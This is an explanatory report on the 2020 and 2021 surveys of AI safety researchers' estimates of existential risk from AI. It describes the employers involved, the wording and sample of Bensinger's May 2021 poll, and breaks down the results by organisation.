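# Surveys of AI safety researchers by employer, 2020 to 2021: risk estimates at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and academic centres

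## Who employed AI safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what people intend and how to keep very capable systems from causing large-scale harm. By rough counts from the time, about 50 people worldwide worked full-time on the technical side in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021, though such counts depend heavily on who qualifies. In August 2020 and May 2021, members of this small field were surveyed about the danger of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and respondents to the 2021 survey could name their employer. That survey went to staff at six organisations: the companies OpenAI and DeepMind, the nonprofit MIRI, university centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy.

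### Terms and some arithmetic

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the value humanity's future could have had. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) defines it in nearly the same way, as humanity going extinct early or losing its long-term potential. Loss of potential includes futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer achieve most of what they might have. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% may therefore put the chance of extinction lower.

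An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people who built or deployed it intended. Alignment is the opposite, and also the name of the research problem, which TIME describes as "ensuring AI systems behave as their creators intend". Misalignment is one of several routes to catastrophe. For example, a dictator whose AI system is perfectly obedient has no alignment problem but may still put everyone else in serious danger. Technical safety researchers work on making systems reliably do what is intended, strategy researchers study the governance, forecasting or politics of advanced AI, and some people do both.

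The 2020 scenario survey collected conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing happening, assuming another does. If a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and, assuming one occurs, a 10% chance that it takes the form of a war, the overall chance of catastrophe through an AI-driven war is 10% of 20%, or 2%. Someone who put the total risk at 1% could give the same conditional answer of 10%, so conditional answers alone don't show how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is.

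The mean of a set of answers is their sum divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five researchers put a risk at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 80%, the median is 10%, but the mean is 24%, which is higher than four of the five estimates. Estimates of AI risk are often skewed like this, and with only a handful of respondents per employer, one high answer can make an organisation's researchers seem more worried than most of them are.

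### The nonprofit, the university centres and their funder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the six. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000. Its researchers worked mostly on mathematical questions about what an agent is and how it should reason, for instance when it is part of the world it reasons about or when it builds other agents. Their policy was to keep most of their results private. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had been disappointing, and most of its engineers left as the work wound down. The research team had about 17 members in May 2021. Since 2024, MIRI has put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research.

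Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its philosophers, computer scientists, economists and other researchers studied the long-run prospects of civilisation, with AI safety and AI governance among their main subjects. Sandberg, who worked there, puts its peak at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, including people who worked on biological risks, ethics and many other subjects besides AI. FHI's largest team, on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, so FHI could not replace staff who left at the time of either survey. According to its closing statement, FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

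The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, looked more like an ordinary computer science group. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) listed 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective set by a designer. CHAI's researchers wanted instead to build machines that try to help people get what they prefer, remain unsure what that is, and learn about it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. Russell concedes that this argument fails if the machine wrongly becomes certain that it knows what people want. CHAI seems to be still active, since its *Our People* lists a faculty member who was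 recruiting doctoral students for autumn 2025.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was a grant-making organisation that also employed researchers, who wrote long reports on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. It influenced the field more through its grants. It funded the creation of CHAI, partly because it hoped an academic centre would draw more researchers into AI safety. It became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although according to Sandberg, hiring limits left much of the second grant unspent. It also funded MIRI and gave OpenAI $30 million, after which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board. Of the other five employers, only DeepMind is not among these grantees. Comparisons of "company" and "nonprofit" opinion in these years therefore involve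 people whose employers had often received money from the same donor.

### The two labs

A lab here means a company that builds the most capable AI systems. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its safety researchers studied problems such as agents that meet a goal as literally stated but not as intended, cause damage while pursuing a goal, or tamper with the feedback used to train them. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

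OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's board. In May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and soon afterwards it started selling access. Its main alignment group trained models on human judgments. People compared pairs of outputs, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the language model was then trained to score well on those predictions. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Hilton, an OpenAI employee, counted 7 members in the group at the end of 2020. He estimated that by August 2022 the company had about 30 alignment researchers, roughly 100 people working to make the systems more capable, and 15 working on policy.

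OpenAI's safety staff has since turned over again. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024. By August, eight more researchers concerned with the dangers of human-level AI had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later disbanded a seven-person "mission alignment" team that it had created in 2024, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

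### The departures from OpenAI before the 2021 poll

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project with less emphasis on products. AI Business (2021) reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic* that Daniela Amodei, the vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine others had also left. Commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, added names as they emerged, including Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who led the work on interpretability (finding out what the parts of a neural network compute).

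The new company, Anthropic, announced its first 124 million dollars of investment on 28 May 2021, two days after the 2021 poll closed (Anthropic, 2021). It planned to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and now competes directly with OpenAI and Google. The poll had no separate channel for Anthropic's staff, though Rob Bensinger, who ran it, wrote directly to people who had recently left OpenAI.

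How much of its safety staff OpenAI lost depends on who counts as safety staff. Hilton points out that none of the seven people in the main alignment group went to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI in August 2022, which corrects the story that the whole team walked out. But this count leaves out Olah, whose departure ended most interpretability research at OpenAI. It also leaves out both Amodeis, although Daniela had overseen the safety teams and Dario had built some of them. Hilton later added a note that the figure alone does not give a complete picture of the split.

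Paul Christiano, who had managed OpenAI's alignment group, left separately at the end of January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that at first had one staff member. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session held days before the poll opened, Christiano said the main reason for leaving was to do more theoretical work. Another reason was that many of the people Christiano talked to at OpenAI had left. Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work, and the group continued there under Jan Leike, who had left DeepMind in June 2020.

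Researchers often changed employers. Rohin Shah moved from CHAI to DeepMind, as did Allan Dafoe from FHI, where he had built the governance team. Some people had two affiliations. Christiano was working at the Alignment Research Center and was also a research associate at FHI when Filan (2021) interviewed him that December. Someone who answered a survey in May 2021 may have joined their listed employer only a few months earlier, and may well have formed their opinions somewhere else.

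### Why employer and opinion might go together

People choose employers whose outlook they share. CHAI's stated aim was to turn AI research towards systems that humans can keep under control, so a student who thinks loss of control is a fantasy has little reason to apply. The effect at the labs is harder to guess. Someone who expects advanced AI to end in disaster may refuse to help a company build it, which would leave less worried people on the staff. But an equally worried person may join because the company has the systems they want to make safe. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that humanity fails at alignment through sloppy work under pressure, even if the problem isn't especially hard, and thought strong teams inside the labs were the best remedy. Hilton had the impression, not based on survey data, that only a minority of OpenAI's employees had joined mainly to reduce existential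 risk, and that this motive was more common among those in safety roles. The views of a lab's safety researchers may therefore differ from those of its other employees.

Sorting also happens when people leave. If the researcher who answered 80% in the earlier example of five moved to a competitor, the mean among the remaining four would drop from 24% to 10%, although nobody had changed their mind. The median would stay at 10%. The departures from OpenAI in the winter of 2020–21 may have had a similar effect, but people left for various reasons, and Christiano's stated reasons had little to do with the size of the risk.

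Colleagues also persuade each other. According to Hilton, some OpenAI employees began to care about existential risk only after they joined. The effect may have been stronger at MIRI because so much there stayed unwritten. Christiano thought that people at MIRI had views, hard to put into words, about why machine learning would tend to produce systems that choose their actions for the sake of distant consequences, and he doubted that these ideas circulated much outside MIRI. An outsider could not simply read the argument and judge it, and more or less had to work at MIRI to learn it. Agreement that arises this way might reflect real insight or a shared mistake, but either way, the views of five colleagues who have spent years talking to each other are not five independent judgments.

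Researchers at the same organisation may agree about risk because people who already agreed went to work there, or because colleagues persuaded each other. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require asking the same people before and after they changed jobs, and neither survey followed anyone over time.

Lab employees see systems before the public does and know something of how seriously managers take safety, so their estimates might deserve extra weight, whether this knowledge makes them more worried or less. They also have salaries, often shares, and an understandable wish not to think of their own work as dangerous. MIRI relied largely on donations and CHAI mainly on gifts, so a researcher at either who concluded that the risk was negligible would have weakened the case for further funding. The motives at labs could lower estimates and those at MIRI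 and CHAI could raise them, but these motives don't show that anyone's estimate was insincere.

Employment can affect what people say in public even if it doesn't change what they believe. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of Hilton's 2022 post, which was mostly favourable to the company. Hilton wrote that the views were personal, and there is no sign that the review changed them. In March 2026, Hilton added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leadership had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". Bensinger removed respondents' names before publishing the 2021 answers, which should have made it easier to be candid, but colleagues may still recognise someone from a row that gives their employer, line of work and a long comment.

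## The May 2021 poll: questions, sample and overall results

The 2021 poll came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety post. In late April, Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) put the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith wrote the report for an Open Philanthropy project, but the estimate was his own and he called it highly unstable. He split the danger into six claims that would all have to be true, gave each a probability and combined them. The first two were that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build the AI systems in question, and that people would have strong incentives to do so.

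Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied on 30 April that this was far too confident, because an estimate of 5% meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen before 2070, and the world looked to him like one in which it would. He guessed that the method was at fault. If a forecaster gives each of six claims 60%, the combined probability is just under 5%, but at 80% each it is 26%, so slightly too much doubt at each step can make the final estimate far too low. The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the six claims were false. Carlsmith answered that people who don't separate the steps can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong, and that he didn't think scenarios outside the six claims made up more than about half of the risk. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, added that good forecasters often split questions this way because people tend to overestimate the chance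 of dramatic events.

They also disagreed about what other researchers believed. Bensinger complained that people in the effective altruism movement kept publishing estimates from the low end of what specialists thought. For example, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at between 1% and 10%. He countered with his own guess from September 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. Rohin Shah of DeepMind offered to bet against this the same day, and Carlsmith said the guess didn't fit his own evidence about researchers outside MIRI. On 1 May Bensinger wrote that he and Shah were emailing about it and might check with a survey. The poll opened two days later.

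Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in a May 2022 note in the later version of the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

### The two questions

In Question 1, Bensinger asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less" than it might have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. Question 2 described the same outcome but attributed it to "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Respondents could enter any probability or odds. Neither question had a deadline, so the answers cover the whole future, whereas Carlsmith's 5% estimate covered only the period to 2070. Neither question put a number on "drastically", but every respondent could see the form's title, "Existential risk from AI".

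Bensinger had planned to ask only Question 1. The researcher Carl Shulman proposed adding something like Question 2, and Shulman, Shah, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger commented on drafts of the wording.

Research can only be "too little" relative to some larger amount, so Bensinger specified a comparison for Question 1 in a clarification called Note B. Respondents were to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that civilisation there puts a huge effort into technical safety. As an example, he suggested imagining that someone uses whole-brain emulation, a technology for running a copy of a human mind on a computer, to gather ten thousand top researchers. Well managed and coordinated, they work on technical safety for 200 subjective years and finish well before anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people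 across the board). Subjective years are years as the researchers experience them, so emulations running a hundred times faster than a human brain would get through the 200 years in two calendar years. Respondents also had to assume that the emulation technology changes nothing else about the world.

This comes to two million years of research, or 20,000 years of work by 100 full-time researchers. But the comparison is still with something people might achieve through work. Note B excluded the more demanding comparison with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

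Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that misaligned AI ruins the future. She thinks the chance would still be 15% with the ten thousand researchers, because a company in a hurry might ignore their findings. She would answer 40% to Question 2 but only 25% to Question 1, since research would have removed only 25 percentage points of the risk. Another researcher might put the risk from misalignment at 20% and think that enough research would remove all of it. He also sees a 5% chance that someone ruins the future with a perfectly obedient AI system, for instance by having it design a weapon, because nobody had worked out how to make such systems refuse. Bensinger defined technical safety research as work on getting very capable AI to produce reliably good long-term outcomes, which is broad enough to include that problem, so this researcher would answer 25% to Question 1 and 20%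 to Question 2.

Of the 43 respondents who gave a single number for each question, 29 gave a higher probability for Question 2, 9 gave the same probability for both and 5 gave a higher probability for Question 1.

Note B changed how some readers understood Question 1. On 28 May, before releasing any answers, Bensinger posted the questions and method on two forums and invited readers to guess the results. One reader of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* put his own answer to Question 1 at 2.5% before reading the note and 4% afterwards. He also found the imagined world odd, because he thought ten thousand capable people with 200 years to work would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and would move into moral philosophy and governance, whatever their job description. A reader of *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*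 on LessWrong wrote that the note had completely changed what the question seemed to mean. Respondents who skipped the notes may therefore have understood the question differently from colleagues who read them.

### Who received the poll

The original plan also covered a narrower group, technical safety researchers at CHAI, DeepMind, FHI, MIRI and OpenAI. At Shah's suggestion, Bensinger added Open Philanthropy and people who worked on strategy and forecasting.

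He wrote directly to his colleagues on MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI, suggested most of the names of those former employees. He also asked one person at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass the poll on to every colleague who was researching long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. The sample therefore included people who had moved on, including one respondent who had not worked on AI for about four years.

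The poll was open for 23 days, from 3 to 26 May. Some people received it only on 17 May and had nine days to answer, but this probably reduced the number of responses only slightly, since they answered at about the same rate as those who received it at the start.

Bensinger estimated that about 117 people received the poll, but three of the counts behind that total were rough. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory that might have been off by one or two. FHI's representative sent the poll to a fairly broad list and thought that five to eight people on it might not qualify. At OpenAI, Barnes posted the poll in a Slack channel with 85 members and told them to reply only if they fitted the description. The total includes her guess at how many of them did.

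Forty-four people responded, a response rate of about 38%. The errors at CHAI and FHI hardly affect this figure. Excluding eight of the FHI recipients would raise it to 40%, assuming none of the eight answered. The guess about OpenAI could matter more, because the true rate would be about 32% if Barnes missed 20 people who fitted the description.

Whatever the exact response rate, most recipients did not answer, possibly for reasons related to their views. Researchers who thought the existential risk was negligible might have ignored the survey, as might those who were very worried but disliked putting numbers on it. Bensinger himself noted that respondents who had followed the forum argument might have anchored on the numbers in it, and might have wanted to please an author who they knew considered the risk high. Some respondents evidently gave their names, since he removed names before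 publishing, so they knew that a MIRI employee would see which answers were theirs. He also checked whether his MIRI colleagues were more likely to respond than others. They made up about 15% of recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference of about one person.

### Who answered

Respondents could tick one box on the form if they were doing, or had done, a lot of technical AI safety research, and another if the same was true of governance research or strategy analysis related to AGI or "transformative AI" (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). Twenty-six people ticked only the technical box, ten only the strategy box, two both and six neither. Respondents classified themselves, and the form didn't define "a lot", so some of the six may do the same work as people who ticked a box.

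The employer field was optional, and 27 of the 44 respondents filled it in. The 17 who left it blank include people with no affiliation and people who chose not to give one.

None of the 27 named DeepMind. The chart key that Bensinger posted on 28 May, two days after the poll closed, still listed a colour for DeepMind, perhaps to avoid revealing whether anyone there had responded, but no point on the finished chart has that colour. Either nobody at DeepMind answered, or those who did are among the 17 who left their affiliation blank. The published answers don't show which, and none can be identified as a DeepMind researcher's. Any apparent comparison in the poll between labs and other employers includes only one lab, OpenAI.

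### The overall results

The mean answer was about 30% for Question 1 and 40% for Question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. These averages exclude one person who gave ranges (10% to 50% for Question 1 and 10% to 90% for Question 2) because their estimates were too unstable for a single number. The other 43 respondents' answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on both questions.

| Probability given | Question 1: too little safety research | Question 2: AI not doing what its deployers intended |
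|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6 people | 4 people |
| 10% to 19% | 14 | 10 |
| 20% to 49% | 12 | 11 |
| 50% to 89% | 8 | 13 |
| 90% or more | 3 | 5 |

The 11 people who answered 50% or more raise the mean for Question 1, and the mean of the other 32 is 15%. High answers were more common on Question 2, where 18 of the 43 gave a probability of at least 50% that the future would lose a drastic share of its possible value because AI did not do what its deployers wanted. The answers vary so widely that neither average describes a shared opinion. Many respondents said that their numbers were rough, and one had spent about three minutes on them.

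The gap between the two means gives some idea of how much respondents thought research could achieve. If the 30% is part of the 40%, they believed on average that an enormous research effort would remove about three quarters of the misalignment risk. This estimate is approximate because some respondents counted other dangers in Question 1.

The answers were higher than most forecasters on the forums had expected. A commenter later scored six readers' guesses and found that five had put the median for Question 1 too low. The sixth had guessed 64%. Sam Clarke, one of the researchers behind the 2020 scenario survey, guessed 5%.

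The answers were lower than Bensinger had predicted in 2017. Nineteen respondents named one of the five organisations in his guess and ticked at least one of the work boxes. Eleven of them, or 58%, gave Question 1 more than 10%, well short of his 80%. Among those who had ticked the technical box, it was 10 of 15, or 67%. Bensinger accepted that this cast doubt on his original claim, though he thought the field had probably changed since 2017 as well. The result depends heavily on his threshold, because five of the 19 answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "10% or more", he would have been right, with 16 of 19, or 84%.

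He later used the poll to argue that people in machine learning were not taking the danger seriously enough. In his April 2023 essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, he wrote that 91% of the long-term AI researchers in the poll had given Question 2 a double-digit probability, and he listed their employers as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and "what would become Anthropic". The percentage matches the published answers, in which 39 of 43 people gave 10% or more. But it covers only those who replied, and those 39 are only a third of the people who received the poll. The list of employers is also misleading, because it includes DeepMind, which no respondent named, and leaves out FHI, which more respondents named than any other organisation.

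One reader of the essay compared this use of the poll to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. The comparison is a little unfair to Bensinger, who did say that the people polled were researchers on long-term AI topics. But people seldom take up AI safety unless they already think AI might be dangerous, so even a 100% response rate would have revealed little about what other AI researchers thought.

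## Answers by employer in the 2021 poll

Bensinger published the answers as a spreadsheet with one row per respondent, in random order. In the accompanying post, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), he wrote that he did not plan to analyse the data and that anyone else was welcome to. The figures below, in per cent, are calculated from that spreadsheet.

| Employer named | People | Question 1 mean | Question 1 median | Question 2 mean | Question 2 median | Question 2 range |
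|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 26 | 2 to 30 |
| MIRI | 5 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 66 to 98 |
| FHI | 10 | 19.1 | 10 | 26.8 | 15 | 10 to 56 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 15 to 63 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 6 to 50 |
| None stated | 17 | 33.3 | 20 | 44.6 | 35 | 3 to 95 |

The averages in the last row cover the 16 people who gave single numbers.

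Bensinger standardised the employers' names, and the spreadsheet has no label for former staff, so the six respondents listed under OpenAI may include some of the people he wrote to who had recently left. Other former employees may have left the employer field blank.

### MIRI, OpenAI and the rest

As a group, MIRI's researchers gave much higher risk estimates than respondents who named other employers. On Question 2, the lowest answer from MIRI was 66%, and the highest from any other named employer was 63%, from one of the two respondents at CHAI. The answers to Question 1 overlap slightly, because one MIRI researcher gave 26%, which is just above the highest answers at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy (both 25%) and below three answers from FHI and CHAI.

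The five MIRI respondents agreed less than their averages suggest. Someone who answers 66% to Question 2 and someone who answers 98% both expect that kind of disaster, but the first sees a 34% chance of avoiding it, which is 17 times the 2% chance the second sees.

OpenAI's six respondents had the lowest mean on both questions, but their medians were higher than FHI's on both, 12.5% against 10% and 26% against 15%. Whether OpenAI or FHI appears more worried therefore depends on whether the mean or the median is used. OpenAI's mean is low because nobody there gave a high number. None of the six went above 30% on Question 2, while four of the ten at FHI, two of the four at Open Philanthropy and one of the two at CHAI gave 40% or more.

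Any comparison between OpenAI and everyone else depends heavily on whether MIRI is included. The other 21 people who named an employer had a median of 50% on Question 2, nearly twice OpenAI's 26%. Without the five from MIRI, the median of the remaining 16 is 25%. On Question 1, those 16 had a median of 12.5%, the same as OpenAI's. The 25% is halfway between answers of 15% and 35%, so one more respondent could have moved it by ten points in either direction. The means on Question 2 still differ without MIRI, at about 30% for the 16 and 21% for OpenAI, because some of the 16 gave high answers and no one at OpenAI did.

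The poll offers little evidence that the typical safety researcher at OpenAI was less worried than the typical one at FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy. It is somewhat more consistent with OpenAI having fewer very worried people, though with six respondents this could easily be due to chance.

The 17 people who named no employer had a higher mean answer to Question 2 than any named group except MIRI. Five of them gave 70% or more, and some of those five may work at MIRI.

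### Disagreement among colleagues

Three of the six people at OpenAI answered 30% to Question 2, and the others gave 22%, 10% and 2%. The person who put the chance of disaster at 2% added that this was not because they doubted AGI would be built, which they thought about 94% likely. They evidently expected it to turn out well.

One of the three who answered 30% had worked in the field for about six years and said their estimates had barely changed in the last two. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 during that time, and seeing it up close had apparently not changed this person's estimates much. Another of the three had not thought about the question for long.

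Only one of the six gave substantive reasons for their numbers. Bensinger noticed that across the whole poll, people who gave high probabilities left more substantive comments, though he did not know why. The spreadsheet therefore contains a lot about why people at MIRI were worried but very little about why people at OpenAI were less worried.

At FHI, six of the ten respondents answered between 10% and 15% to Question 2, four answered between 40% and 56%, and nobody gave a number in between. The mean of 26.8% therefore describes no one at FHI. All four of the higher answers also came with comments that make them hard to take at face value:

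- One person answered 50% but was counting futures that disappoint because humanity never builds sufficiently advanced AI. On what they considered the most plausible narrow reading of the question, their answer was more like 15%.
- The person who answered 56% had read the question as asking about AI systems that do things which are bad for the future. They pointed out that the people deploying AI may have bad intentions, in which case disobedient systems could be an improvement, and on a literal reading they would have answered about 38%.
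- Another gave 50% to both questions and described two dangers. Individuals might do harm with powerful AI before society has adapted to it, or science sped up by AI might produce a happiness drug that leaves humanity content to live as monks. Neither danger requires an AI system to do something its deployers did not intend.
- The fourth answered 40% and wrote that they were so uncertain that people shouldn't take the numbers seriously.

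If the first two had answered with their alternative figures, FHI's mean on Question 2 would have been 21.5%, less than a point above OpenAI's. OpenAI's mean would not have changed, because nobody there offered an alternative figure for that question. Most of the difference between the means therefore comes from how those two people read the question.

One MIRI researcher answered 96% to Question 2, partly because they expected the people deploying AI not to care what it did, and still counted the resulting deaths as unintended. Without those cases, they would have said about 85%. That answer would lower MIRI's mean from 80% to about 78%, still more than double that of any other named employer except CHAI.

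CHAI's averages are close to meaningless because they come from only two respondents, whose answers were far apart. One gave 10% and 15% after about three minutes' thought, and the other gave 68% and 63%. The mean is 39% on both questions, at least 24 points from either person's answer. The second respondent had rounded to the nearest three percentage points but warned that a few more hours of thinking, or a change of mood, could move the answer by tens of points. That respondent may not have been at CHAI, since the label also covers the rest of UC Berkeley.

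Open Philanthropy's four respondents answered Question 2 with 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%. The person who answered 6% also answered 5% to Question 1, which puts them near the bottom of the whole poll. Open Philanthropy's researchers wrote long public reports about AI risk, but their own estimates evidently didn't converge.

### The gap between the two questions

Someone who gives a much higher answer to Question 2 than to Question 1 usually thinks that a large part of the danger from misaligned AI would remain even after an enormous research effort.

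| Employer named | Question 2 mean minus Question 1 mean, in percentage points | Question 1 mean as a share of Question 2 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 19.0 | 46% |
| MIRI | 10.0 | 88% |
| OpenAI | 7.9 | 62% |
| FHI | 7.7 | 71% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 0 | 100% |

The gap is widest at Open Philanthropy. Taken literally, the answers of its four respondents imply that, on average, they thought ten thousand researchers working for 200 years would remove a little under half of the risk from misaligned AI. The answers of MIRI's five imply nearly nine tenths. These shares are only approximate because some people counted other dangers in Question 1, and one or two people account for most of each gap. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the funder and the research institute disagree about what research can achieve.

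At Open Philanthropy, the two people who answered 50% to Question 2 gave only 20% and 15% to Question 1. The first explained that work on how AI is deployed seemed really important and that they did not count it as technical research. The second included a more philosophical possibility, that what people want may depend so much on the order in which they think things through that any AI, however well built, would shape their wishes arbitrarily. People might then end up in a world they would have disliked if they had reflected slightly differently. More research could hardly prevent this if no better outcome was ever available, so the possibility raises the answer to Question 2 but not the answer to Question 1. The respondent conceded that it was perhaps not a central example of a drastically worse future.

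The researcher who answered 26% and 66% contributed most to MIRI's gap. They gave three reasons: whoever builds the first transformative AI may apply the solution badly or not at all; safe systems may always be less capable than unsafe ones, so competition would favour the unsafe ones; and alignment may be impossible. Two other MIRI researchers gave a higher answer to Question 1 than to Question 2, which narrows the average gap.

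Only one OpenAI respondent explained their numbers. They were unsure what the ten thousand researchers would do with their results. The respondent was much more optimistic if the researchers built AGI themselves, taking as long as they needed, than if they wrote a blueprint and handed it to a company that might ignore it. The respondent assumed the researchers would write a blueprint, and answered 15% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2. If they had assumed the researchers would build AGI, they would have answered about 30% to both questions, because the research would then have removed nearly all of the risk. This would have raised OpenAI's mean on Question 1 from 12.8% to 15.3%.

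One person at FHI also worried that someone might find a solution and the builders of AGI might not use it, and gave this as the reason for answering 10% to Question 1 and 12% to Question 2. The person at CHAI who answered 68% and 63% shared the worry but counted it under Question 1, because they saw research that nobody applies as a way of not doing enough. CHAI's gap is zero because this person's first answer was five points higher than their second, while the other respondent's was five points lower. People at several employers shared this concern but differed on how large it was and which question it belonged under.

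### The 2017 prediction, employer by employer

A discussion with a non-MIRI researcher he trusted led Bensinger to predict in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk above 10%. He tested this against Question 1, the closest match to his wording, where 11 of the 19 researchers gave more than 10%. The table splits the 19 by employer.

| Employer named | Researchers | More than 10% on Question 1 | 10% or more on Question 1 | More than 10% on Question 2 |
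|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FHI | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepMind | 0 | – | – | – |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

All five researchers at MIRI gave estimates above 10%, as did 6 of the 14 researchers elsewhere (43%). Among technical safety researchers outside MIRI, 5 of 10 did. The prediction was accurate for Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI but far off for researchers elsewhere.

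Carlsmith, who had doubted this part of the claim, had consulted several safety researchers while drafting his report. Rohin Shah thought the prediction was false in 2021 and probably false in 2017 too, though he was less confident about 2017. Bensinger wrote in a later comment that people might have become more optimistic since 2017, but that he would still be very surprised if most researchers were in the range of 1% to 10%, even excluding MIRI. On Question 1, 8 of the 14 respondents outside MIRI gave answers in that range.

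Question 1 may be too strict a test of the 2017 claim, though. That claim was that the research community would fail to solve a problem and that disaster would follow. A researcher who thinks that some safety problem is impossible to solve, and that this will ruin the future, would count as agreeing. But they might give a low answer to Question 1, because more research would not have helped. The MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% had this possibility in mind, among others.

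Question 2 would include that case, but unlike the 2017 claim, it also includes disasters in which someone solved the problem and the builders ignored the solution. The fairest test probably lies somewhere between the two questions. On Question 2, 15 of the 19 (79%) gave more than 10%, one person short of what Bensinger had predicted. Outside MIRI, 10 of 14 (71%) did. This looks much better for him than the result he reported, and he deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering one.

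The three people who gave Question 1 less than 10% were an FHI researcher at 8% and two OpenAI researchers at 5% and about 2%. So few people answered that this is weak evidence about OpenAI, but Bensinger's prediction was least accurate at the one lab in the poll. He suggested that the field had changed since 2017. OpenAI had changed, having lost a number of safety researchers only months before. There is no earlier poll to compare with, so the prediction may have been right when he made it or wrong all along.

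### What readers had forecast

Before the results came out, one reader of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* forecast the mean answer at each of the six organisations. The forecasts and results are in per cent.

| Employer | Question 2 forecast | Question 2 result | Question 1 forecast | Question 1 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 20.7 | 11 | 12.8 |
| FHI | 11 | 26.8 | 7 | 19.1 |
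| DeepMind | 8 | no one named it | 6 | no one named it |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 18 | 39 | 15 | 39 |
| MIRI | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 8 | 35.3 | 6 | 16.3 |

All ten forecasts that can be checked were too low. The reader said they had been "systematically wrong" and attributed this to their relative optimism about the risk. Their forecasts were most accurate for OpenAI, where they missed by about 2 points on Question 1 and 6 on Question 2. They were least accurate for Open Philanthropy, where the mean on Question 2 was more than four times what they expected.

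The reader correctly ranked MIRI as by far the most worried employer and CHAI as second, although CHAI's place depends on one worried respondent. They expected people at OpenAI to be more worried than those at FHI, and those at FHI more than those at Open Philanthropy, but the means on Question 2 were in the reverse order. Their 11% forecast for FHI was closer to the median answer to Question 2, which was 15%, than to the mean. They also expected the gap between the questions to be widest at MIRI, at 10 points. That was the right size for MIRI, but the gap at Open Philanthropy was 19 points, and they had expected only 2.

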